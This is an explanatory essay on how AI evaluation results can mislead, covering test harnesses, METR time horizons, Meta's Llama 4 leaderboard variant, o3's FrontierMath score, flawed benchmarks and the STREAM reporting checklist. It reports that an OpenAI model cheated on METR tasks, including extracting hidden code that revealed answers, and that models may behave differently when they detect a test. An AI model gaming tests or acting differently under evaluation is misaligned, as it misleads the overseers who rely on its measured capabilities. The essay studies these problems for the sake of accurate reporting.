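# Accuracy standards and enforceable reporting for AI evaluation results

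## What an evaluation result claims and how it can mislead

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly test their own models and publish the results themselves. The results usually appear in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which describes a model's evaluations and safeguards. Buyers, investors, regulators and the developers themselves then act on the results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, for example, describes evaluation results as an input to the company's deployment and safety decisions.

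Accuracy standards set out how a developer should report a result. Enforceable reporting means that someone outside the company can check the report and the developer can face legal penalties if it is false. Medicine, science and finance have decades of experience with both, but AI has very little. As of early December 2026, much of the law that applies to AI is new or in litigation.

### The parts of a score

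In September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a model picks up new skills in abstract puzzle environments. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The same model also scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The scores differ because the model was run in two different test harnesses, meaning the software, tools and limits within which an evaluator runs a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* traces the 99.9% to a "Provider Adapter" harness, which it describes as closed to rival developers, and the 62.7% to the benchmark's neutral Standard harness. Both scores are true, but each depends on the harness as well as the model, so a reader who sees either one without its harness learns little.

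A score also depends on which version of the model the evaluator ran. Meta, for example, published a score for Llama 4 from a version that the public did not get. An evaluation's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, enlarged its main task suite in January from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53, so results from before and after that date come from different sets of tasks.

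Seemingly minor limits can also affect a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the research group's conditions for testing models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (small chunks of text), and is cut off at a million. A developer who lifts those limits may well get a higher score. The number of attempts can also raise the score. If a model solves a task once in six tries, it gets a sixth of a point if the evaluator averages the tries, and a full point if the evaluator counts only the best one.

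When people repeat a number, they tend to drop its uncertainty first. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind that measure admits to having no idea whether the "true" figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Reporting checklists such as STREAM ask developers to disclose such details.

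### One model, three time horizons

METR's estimates are in hours because they are time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length *t* of each task. (Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.) The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

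$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, and METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's record. At *t = h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *β* = 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a 24-hour task.

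The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, though people often take it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In follow-up research, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The figure is also based on a 50% success rate, which is poor for any job where mistakes have serious consequences.

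In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before deployment. METR was acting as a third-party evaluator, an outside body that runs its own tests on a model. The trouble was that Sol cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same harness. METR counts as cheating any run in which the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such runs, and the choice swamped everything else:

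| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. But that figure may well be too low, because a run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. If OpenAI's customers had seen only that figure, they could have underestimated Sol.

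The 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, counts finding the answer key as engineering skill. It also comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the lengths of the tasks tested. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with this suite.

The 71-hour estimate is probably the worst of the three to quote, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

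METR called none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on non-public information. It adds that readers should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

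More generally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so an accurate report can still give a wrong picture.

In November, METR followed its June figures with a new round of capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

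### Kinds of inaccuracy

METR published all three Sol figures and explained them. Other ways of handling the same data would have misled people, and they differ in ways that matter to a court:

- Honest error is a mistake that nobody intended. In March 2026 METR corrected a fault in its curve-fitting, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.
- Fabrication is inventing data or results, as when a developer publishes a score on a benchmark that it never ran.
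- Falsification is altering or omitting data, or manipulating the process, so that the record misrepresents what the evaluator did. A developer might delete failed runs from the log and report the success rate of the remainder.
- Selective reporting is publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others, for instance announcing four good benchmark scores out of ten.
- An unlike comparison sets results from different conditions side by side, such as Astra's 99.9% next to a rival's score on the Standard harness.
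- Omission of test conditions leaves the reader unable to interpret a true number. Quoting 11.3 hours for Sol without mentioning the cheating runs would qualify.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a justified exclusion of results from a self-serving one. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional tasks in 11 subject areas in November. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra ranks third with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Astra moves up to first when cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. Leaving them out is defensible because safety filters interfered with the models' work in those areas, but Astra's developer would also have a commercial reason to do it. An advertisement that gave only the resulting rank would look the same whichever reason was behind it.

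Statistical choices also leave room for selective reporting. In the March post on its own error, METR (2026) tried other defensible methods. Fitting different curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Using only the tasks that METR had kept private lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR published all of these results. A developer who ran the same variations in private and published only the highest result would be reporting selectively, and an outsider who saw only that number could not tell.

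### When the benchmark is wrong

A developer can run a benchmark properly and report the exact score, but the result can still be wrong because the benchmark itself is flawed. This happened with some of the field's best-known benchmarks in 2026.

In May Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which left 338. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a rather thin source because it is an aggregator's digest of Epoch's posts. If that is right, the old scores were more misleading about how good the models were at mathematics than about which model was best. Epoch discloses next to the results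 that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

SWE-bench Verified has a longer history of repairs. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in open-source software, and a model passes a problem if its code satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates from an earlier, faultier version. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on the result. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

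OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score around 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had reached.

The audit also found that leaked answers had inflated scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks, which means that those tasks were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Nobody knows how far this inflation offsets the flawed tests' rejection of correct code in any one score.

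OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. A pipeline of AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since OpenAI considers only about 70% of the tasks sound, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, and models could also copy solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it caught some models taking solutions from the projects' change histories.

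Repeating the test does not catch this sort of problem. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents the software and hardware CAIS used and reports that it reproduced OpenAI's published numbers for GPT-5.4. The match is good evidence that OpenAI reported its run correctly, but it is no evidence that the tasks were sound.

### Six questions to ask of any rule

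Whether a misleading result has consequences depends on the law, and legal regimes differ widely. One can compare them by asking the same six questions about each.

METR voluntarily publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, but it skips some models for lack of capacity. Where no law imposes a *duty to report*, a developer can withhold a bad result without making a false statement.

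A narrow rule against false reporting covers only untrue statements, while a broader one also covers true statements that mislead by omission. Reporting 11.3 hours without context would probably comply with the narrow rule but could violate the broader one.

A falsehood may have to be *material*, which in law means important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable reader, buyer, investor or regulator. The METR researcher who wrote about the measure's limits sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, so an error of that size might well be immaterial. The difference between 11 hours and 270 is large enough to be material.

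Laws against false statements differ in the *state of mind* the accuser must show, meaning what the speaker knew or intended. The most demanding rules require intent to deceive. Others require only knowledge that the statement was false, recklessness (ignoring an obvious risk that it was false), or negligence (failing to take reasonable care). Some rules don't require any particular state of mind, so a developer who repeated a false FrontierMath score in good faith could still be liable.

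A third-party evaluator can run its own tests, as METR did. In an audit, an outside party goes further and checks a developer's claims and procedures against non-public evidence, such as the logs of failed runs. The body that checks need not be the one that enforces. METR could examine Sol but had no power to fine anyone, and a regulator with that power may never see the logs.

The last question is the *penalty*, which can range from a public correction, through fines, repayment and industry bans, to prison. Its size matters less if nobody is likely to detect the false result, and a fine does little to deter misleading scores if it is smaller than the profit from them.

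## Llama 4 and o3: published scores from models the public did not get

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In its announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the version that people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, tested it a week later.

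OpenAI had announced a record mathematics score for its o3 model four months earlier, but the o3 it released did much worse on the same benchmark. Both companies seem to have reported real scores. The problem in both cases was which model produced the score and under what conditions.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena could simply rank models by how often they win, but that would flatter any model that happened to face weak opponents. Instead it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from head-to-head results. Each model *i* has a strength *β*, and the chance that voters prefer *i* to *j* depends on the difference between their strengths:

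$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

LMArena finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess:

$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

On this scale, a model 400 points ahead of another should win ten times for every loss. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%, so models many places apart on the leaderboard can be almost indistinguishable to a user.

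The score is also an estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, calculates that the score's standard error after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents is about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and just over 6 after 3,000.

Votes record what people like, which can differ from what is correct or useful. Length and formatting can sway voters, so LMArena offers a "style control" setting that adjusts for both. Two days after the launch, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on.

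### What Meta put on the leaderboard

Testers soon noticed that the Maverick model on Chatbot Arena behaved differently from the one they had downloaded. Meta had labelled the leaderboard entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and described it as optimised for conversation. When The Verge asked about it, Meta said it experiments with all sorts of versions. Heise called that reply somewhat evasive, but noted that LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions. There was no warning that the score did not apply to the freely available model.

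LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to tighten its policies and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head battles. According to The Decoder, the model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

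The 32nd place, published by 12 April, probably makes the downloadable Maverick look worse than it was. The model was respectable, although its advertising was misleading. The Decoder noted that the same leaderboard put the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the gaps between models were often marginal. On an index of seven standard tests from the ranking firm Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3. Artificial Analysis soon raised Scout's score on that index from 36 to 43, mainly, it seems, by accepting multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A", which its grading had rejected.

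At the same time, Meta faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to early problems at the services hosting the model. None of the evidence about the Chatbot Arena score contradicts his denial, since a developer can tune a model to please voters without training it on test questions.

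In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, the mixing went beyond a single leaderboard entry. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he is not an ideal witness. He had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, he was on bad terms with the new leadership, and he was launching a company on the premise that such models are a dead end. He also didn't say who made which decisions or whether anyone meant to deceive.

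### Twenty-seven private variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena. LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and Singh and colleagues tried to count these models. Eight of their paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this interest.

The team assembled records covering two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. These records did not include private tests, because LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases. So from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" The script voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the rankings, and LMArena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity anyway.

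The researchers used the answers to attribute 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta in a smaller crawl of the separate leaderboard for models that process images, bringing Meta's total to 43. Fourteen models remained unidentified.

Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify its developer. Replies from several anonymous models named ChatGPT, but the models belonged to LMArena, which was testing software that passes prompts on to other companies' models. The researchers attributed one of the 27 variants, code-named unicorn-engine-7, to Meta on the basis of a single reply. The exact count could therefore be off by a few, but the general picture is solid. In a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena said it had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4.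 LMArena raised many objections to the paper but did not dispute the count of 27.

The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta. It describes one provider that tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second. The provider saw the results of its private tests and did not have to publish the results for the other variants. Unpublished trials raise the same problem in medicine, where regulators have had decades to work on it.

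### The best of N

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if every score is an honest measurement. Suppose that a developer tests *N* variants that are all equally good, each with a true score of *μ*. Voting measures each of them with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation *s*. Variant *k* then gets the score

$$X_k = \mu + s Z_k$$

where the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The developer publishes only the highest score. Since *μ* and *s* are the same for every variant, the highest score belongs to the variant with the largest *Z*, and on average

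$$E[\max X_k] = \mu + s\,e_N, \qquad e_N = E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)]$$

To find *e*<sub>N</sub>, note that the largest of *N* draws is below *x* only if all *N* draws are. The probability of that is Φ(*x*)<sup>N</sup>, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw is below *x*. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest draw, and the expected value follows:

$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

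Here φ is the standard normal density. The integral has no simple closed form for large *N*, but a computer evaluates it easily. With *s* = 10 points, the results are:

| Variants tested (*N*) | Expected maximum (*e*<sub>N</sub>) | Expected excess over the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points |

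A developer that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score should expect that score to be about 20 points too high, assuming an error of 10 points per variant. That error is realistic for a private test, since it corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant and LMArena's policy requires at least 1,000. Most of the increase comes from the first few variants, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5 points.

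The selection effect is smaller if the variants' errors are partly shared. For instance, if all the variants were tested in a week when voters were unusually generous, that generosity would raise every score equally and would not affect which variant the developer picks. More votes also shrink the effect, because they reduce *s*. The 20-point figure applies at the moment of selection, before anyone has cast a new vote on the winner.

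The most important assumption is that the variants are equally good. In practice they differ in quality, and this is the main point on which the researchers and LMArena disagree.

### Noise or real differences

For identical variants, the two sides' estimates are close. Singh and colleagues estimate an excess of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, but they use the approximation √(2 ln *N*), which is too high at these sizes. The exact value of *e*<sub>N</sub> gives about 14 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives around 11 points for the same case.

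The researchers' larger figure comes from a simulation of variants with different true strengths, where testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. One summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for 10 variants, which does not match the body text. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result came from how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' strengths, and added that picking out the best variant is "part of a benchmark's job".

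The share of such a gain that is real can be estimated. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting error has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of them should exceed the average by about 2.0 standard deviations, or 45 points. True differences account for four fifths of the variance (400/500), so on average four fifths of the winner's lead, 36 points, is real and the other 9 points are luck.

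On these numbers, LMArena is right that the developer has mostly found a better model, and the luck in its score will fade as new votes come in. But the researchers fairly object that a rival that entered only one variant could not pick the best of several, so the leaderboard partly measures how many variants each company entered. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way. LMArena's defence also assumes that the developer releases the winning variant. Meta advertised one version of Maverick and released another, so people who downloaded Maverick did not get the model voters had preferred.

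Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since two copies measured with an error of 10 points should differ by about 11 points on average. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

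These experiments also give a rough idea of how much luck could have contributed to Maverick's second place. Models in that part of the leaderboard were about 3.5 points apart, so a 20-point excess would move a model up five or six places. Maverick fell 30 places when LMArena tested the downloadable version. The spacing may be different near the top, but luck alone is a poor explanation for a drop of that size, and tuning for voters is a much better one.

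Tuning of this kind can raise a model's score without making the model better in general. Developers who test private variants receive users' conversations from LMArena. The researchers trained one base model on three data mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data, then measured each version's win rate against an older Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the leaderboard. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed about the same, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so nobody has shown the same gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings, which makes some gain there likely, though not necessarily one of the same size.

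LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that it published its rules on testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. By its count, Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, though some of Cohere's nine were part of the researchers' own experiment. LMArena claims that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place.

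### o3's score on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored much above 2%. On the launch livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that OpenAI was seeing over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and using more of it lets the model explore more approaches to a hard problem. OpenAI also published a lower score, obtained without the extra computation.

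The public could not use o3 until April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI then tested the released model and published a score of around 10% on 18 April.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Even if each run had used only 150 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, and the gap was 15. Three other explanations were on offer, and they don't exclude each other:

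- OpenAI had given the December model more computation. Its own lower figure roughly matched Epoch's result, which supports this explanation.
- The released model was a different version. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, OpenAI described it as "tuned for speed".
- Epoch noted that its testing setup probably differed from OpenAI's, including in the set of problems.

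Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these contributed. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the December model and the released one on the same problems with the same computation, but OpenAI never released the December model. Epoch also later found errors in many of the benchmark's problems, which affect both scores.

OpenAI's conduct compares fairly well with Meta's on one point. In December it was previewing a model that nobody could yet buy, and Chen stated the main condition, which concerned computation, on the livestream. Meta advertised its score on the day it released a different model under the same name. But people remembered the 25% figure, and they could not have learned from Chen's caveat that the eventual product would score less than half as much. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion in April by publishing a new FrontierMath score for the released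 version.

### Who owned the questions

FrontierMath looked independent because Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding came to light on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's 25.2% score.

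According to Epoch AI's later account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising at the time. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so other developers could not study them as OpenAI could.

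The contract also delayed disclosure, because Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not disclose who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch accepts blame for not telling them, since the contract did not prevent it from doing so.

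OpenAI's access to the answers weakens the score as evidence of o3's ability, although it is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on them, and nobody has produced such evidence. OpenAI ran the test in-house, on questions it owned and with the solutions available. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25% claim. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has them can try different prompts and settings and keep whichever gives the highest score, which is the best-of-*N* problem again.

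The 50 held-back problems are a sensible remedy, because no developer has the solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250 than on these, and the two sets were equally hard, that would suggest that access had helped. But 50 problems are so few that only a large advantage would show up. A model with a true success rate of 25% would score between about 13% and 37% on them 95% of the time.

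### Consequences for the companies and the leaderboard

The consequences at Meta were internal. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun added that many people had left and more would follow. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) links the shake-up to both the accusations about benchmarks and the model's poor reception, so it is hard to say how much of it was a penalty for the misleading score.

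The leaderboard also lost some credibility. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had become "a bit suspicious" of it. A Gemini model had ranked far above all others but seemed worse to him when he used it, and small models with little knowledge of the world kept appearing near the top.

LMArena changed its rules in response to the criticism. Under a policy published in September, it admits a model to the leaderboard only if the public can get it through open weights, a paid API or a service such as ChatGPT (LMArena, 2025). This should keep out models like the experimental Maverick, provided LMArena checks that the version it tested is the one available to the public. LMArena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters, while officially listing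 only 47 as retired.

The same policy marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. This reduces the selection effect without removing it immediately. Suppose the best of 27 variants has a 20-point excess after 1,200 private votes. If LMArena pools those votes with 2,000 fresh ones, the excess falls to about 7.5 points. Counting only the fresh votes would remove it.

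The researchers had asked LMArena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants a company can test at once, for example at three. The September policy does neither. Developers may still test many variants under code names, get the results privately and withdraw any model they like, so a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a score comes from the only variant tested or the best of 27.

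Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start in future work. Epoch and LMArena both made their corrections voluntarily, and neither could punish a developer except by removing or relabelling a score.

Neither The Decoder nor Small mentions a lawsuit or a fine in describing the fallout at Meta, but that is only weak evidence that there was none. A rule against false statements would probably not cover how either company described its score, because both descriptions were literally true as far as anyone has shown. Meta's launch post, which Willison also reproduced, attributed the 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and Chen attributed o3's score to heavy computation.

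A rule against misleading omissions might apply to Meta's Llama 4 score. The difference between second and 32nd place could well matter to a company choosing a model, and LeCun's remark would be relevant to what Meta knew if someone with first-hand knowledge confirmed it. The accuser might still struggle to show a loss, because anyone could download Llama 4 and test it before relying on it.

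## STREAM and other reporting checklists for AI evaluations

Meta disclosed that its 1417 score on Chatbot Arena came from an experimental version of Maverick, but did not say how the downloadable version's performance would differ. A reporting checklist is meant to prevent such gaps by listing the details that a developer should publish with a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria. To satisfy it, a developer that tested only other versions of a model has to estimate how the released version's capabilities differ.

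STREAM applies to benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A high score on such a test may require the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, which gives the developer an incentive to report a score that is too low. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything by testing only a model whose safety filters block many of the answers, even though users may later find a way around the filters.

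Seven of the checklist's eight authors come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford University, and one is independent. They started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight. The three lead authors separately extended it, based on gaps they had noticed in recent system cards, and then merged their drafts. After that they took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real system cards, which showed where the wording needed to be clearer.

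Consulting the companies probably made the standard more practical, but it also gave developers a say in the rules for their own reports. McCaslin and colleagues changed or dropped criteria that the people they consulted considered too sensitive.

### Minimum and full credit

Each criterion has a minimum and usually a further requirement for full credit. The table gives one example from each of STREAM's six groups.

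| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer | Whether the sample is typical of the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How someone produced the answer key | Any quality checks on the key |
| Model elicitation (how the tester got the model to perform) | 3 | Which versions the developer tested, with which safeguards | If none was the released version, an estimate of the difference in capability |
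| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance (usually human scores) | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

A grader gives a card one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partially satisfying it, and zero otherwise. Half a point requires meeting all of the criterion's minimum requirements, so extra detail can't make up for a missing basic fact. A full point also requires meeting all or most of the criterion's other requirements. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

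No single test is subject to all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Six criteria concern grading by people or by another AI model and don't apply to multiple-choice tests. Others depend on whether the developer compared the model with people. Twenty criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison, and 23 apply to a test with written answers that people grade.

All the information has to be in the system card itself. If a benchmark's original paper reports human scores but the card omits them, the card gets no credit for them. This matters because developers often alter benchmarks. For o3's system card, for example, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions, so human scores on the original would be a poor comparison.

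The main exception is that a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the card.

### Rewriting "above expert level"

McCaslin and colleagues complain that system cards may describe a model as "above human average" without defining which humans they mean. Suppose that a card makes a similar claim (this example and all its numbers are invented):

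> The model scores above expert level.

A reader can't check this without knowing the test and both scores, so the developer adds them:

> On a multiple-choice test of 120 questions about failed laboratory experiments, the model's mean score was 61%. The experts' mean score was 54%.

The model now seems to have won by 7 points. But STREAM also requires a measure of uncertainty for the model's score, and full credit requires one for the human score too, along with the number of runs:

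> The model's mean score over ten full runs was 61% (95% confidence interval 52–70%). The experts' mean score was 54% (45–63%).

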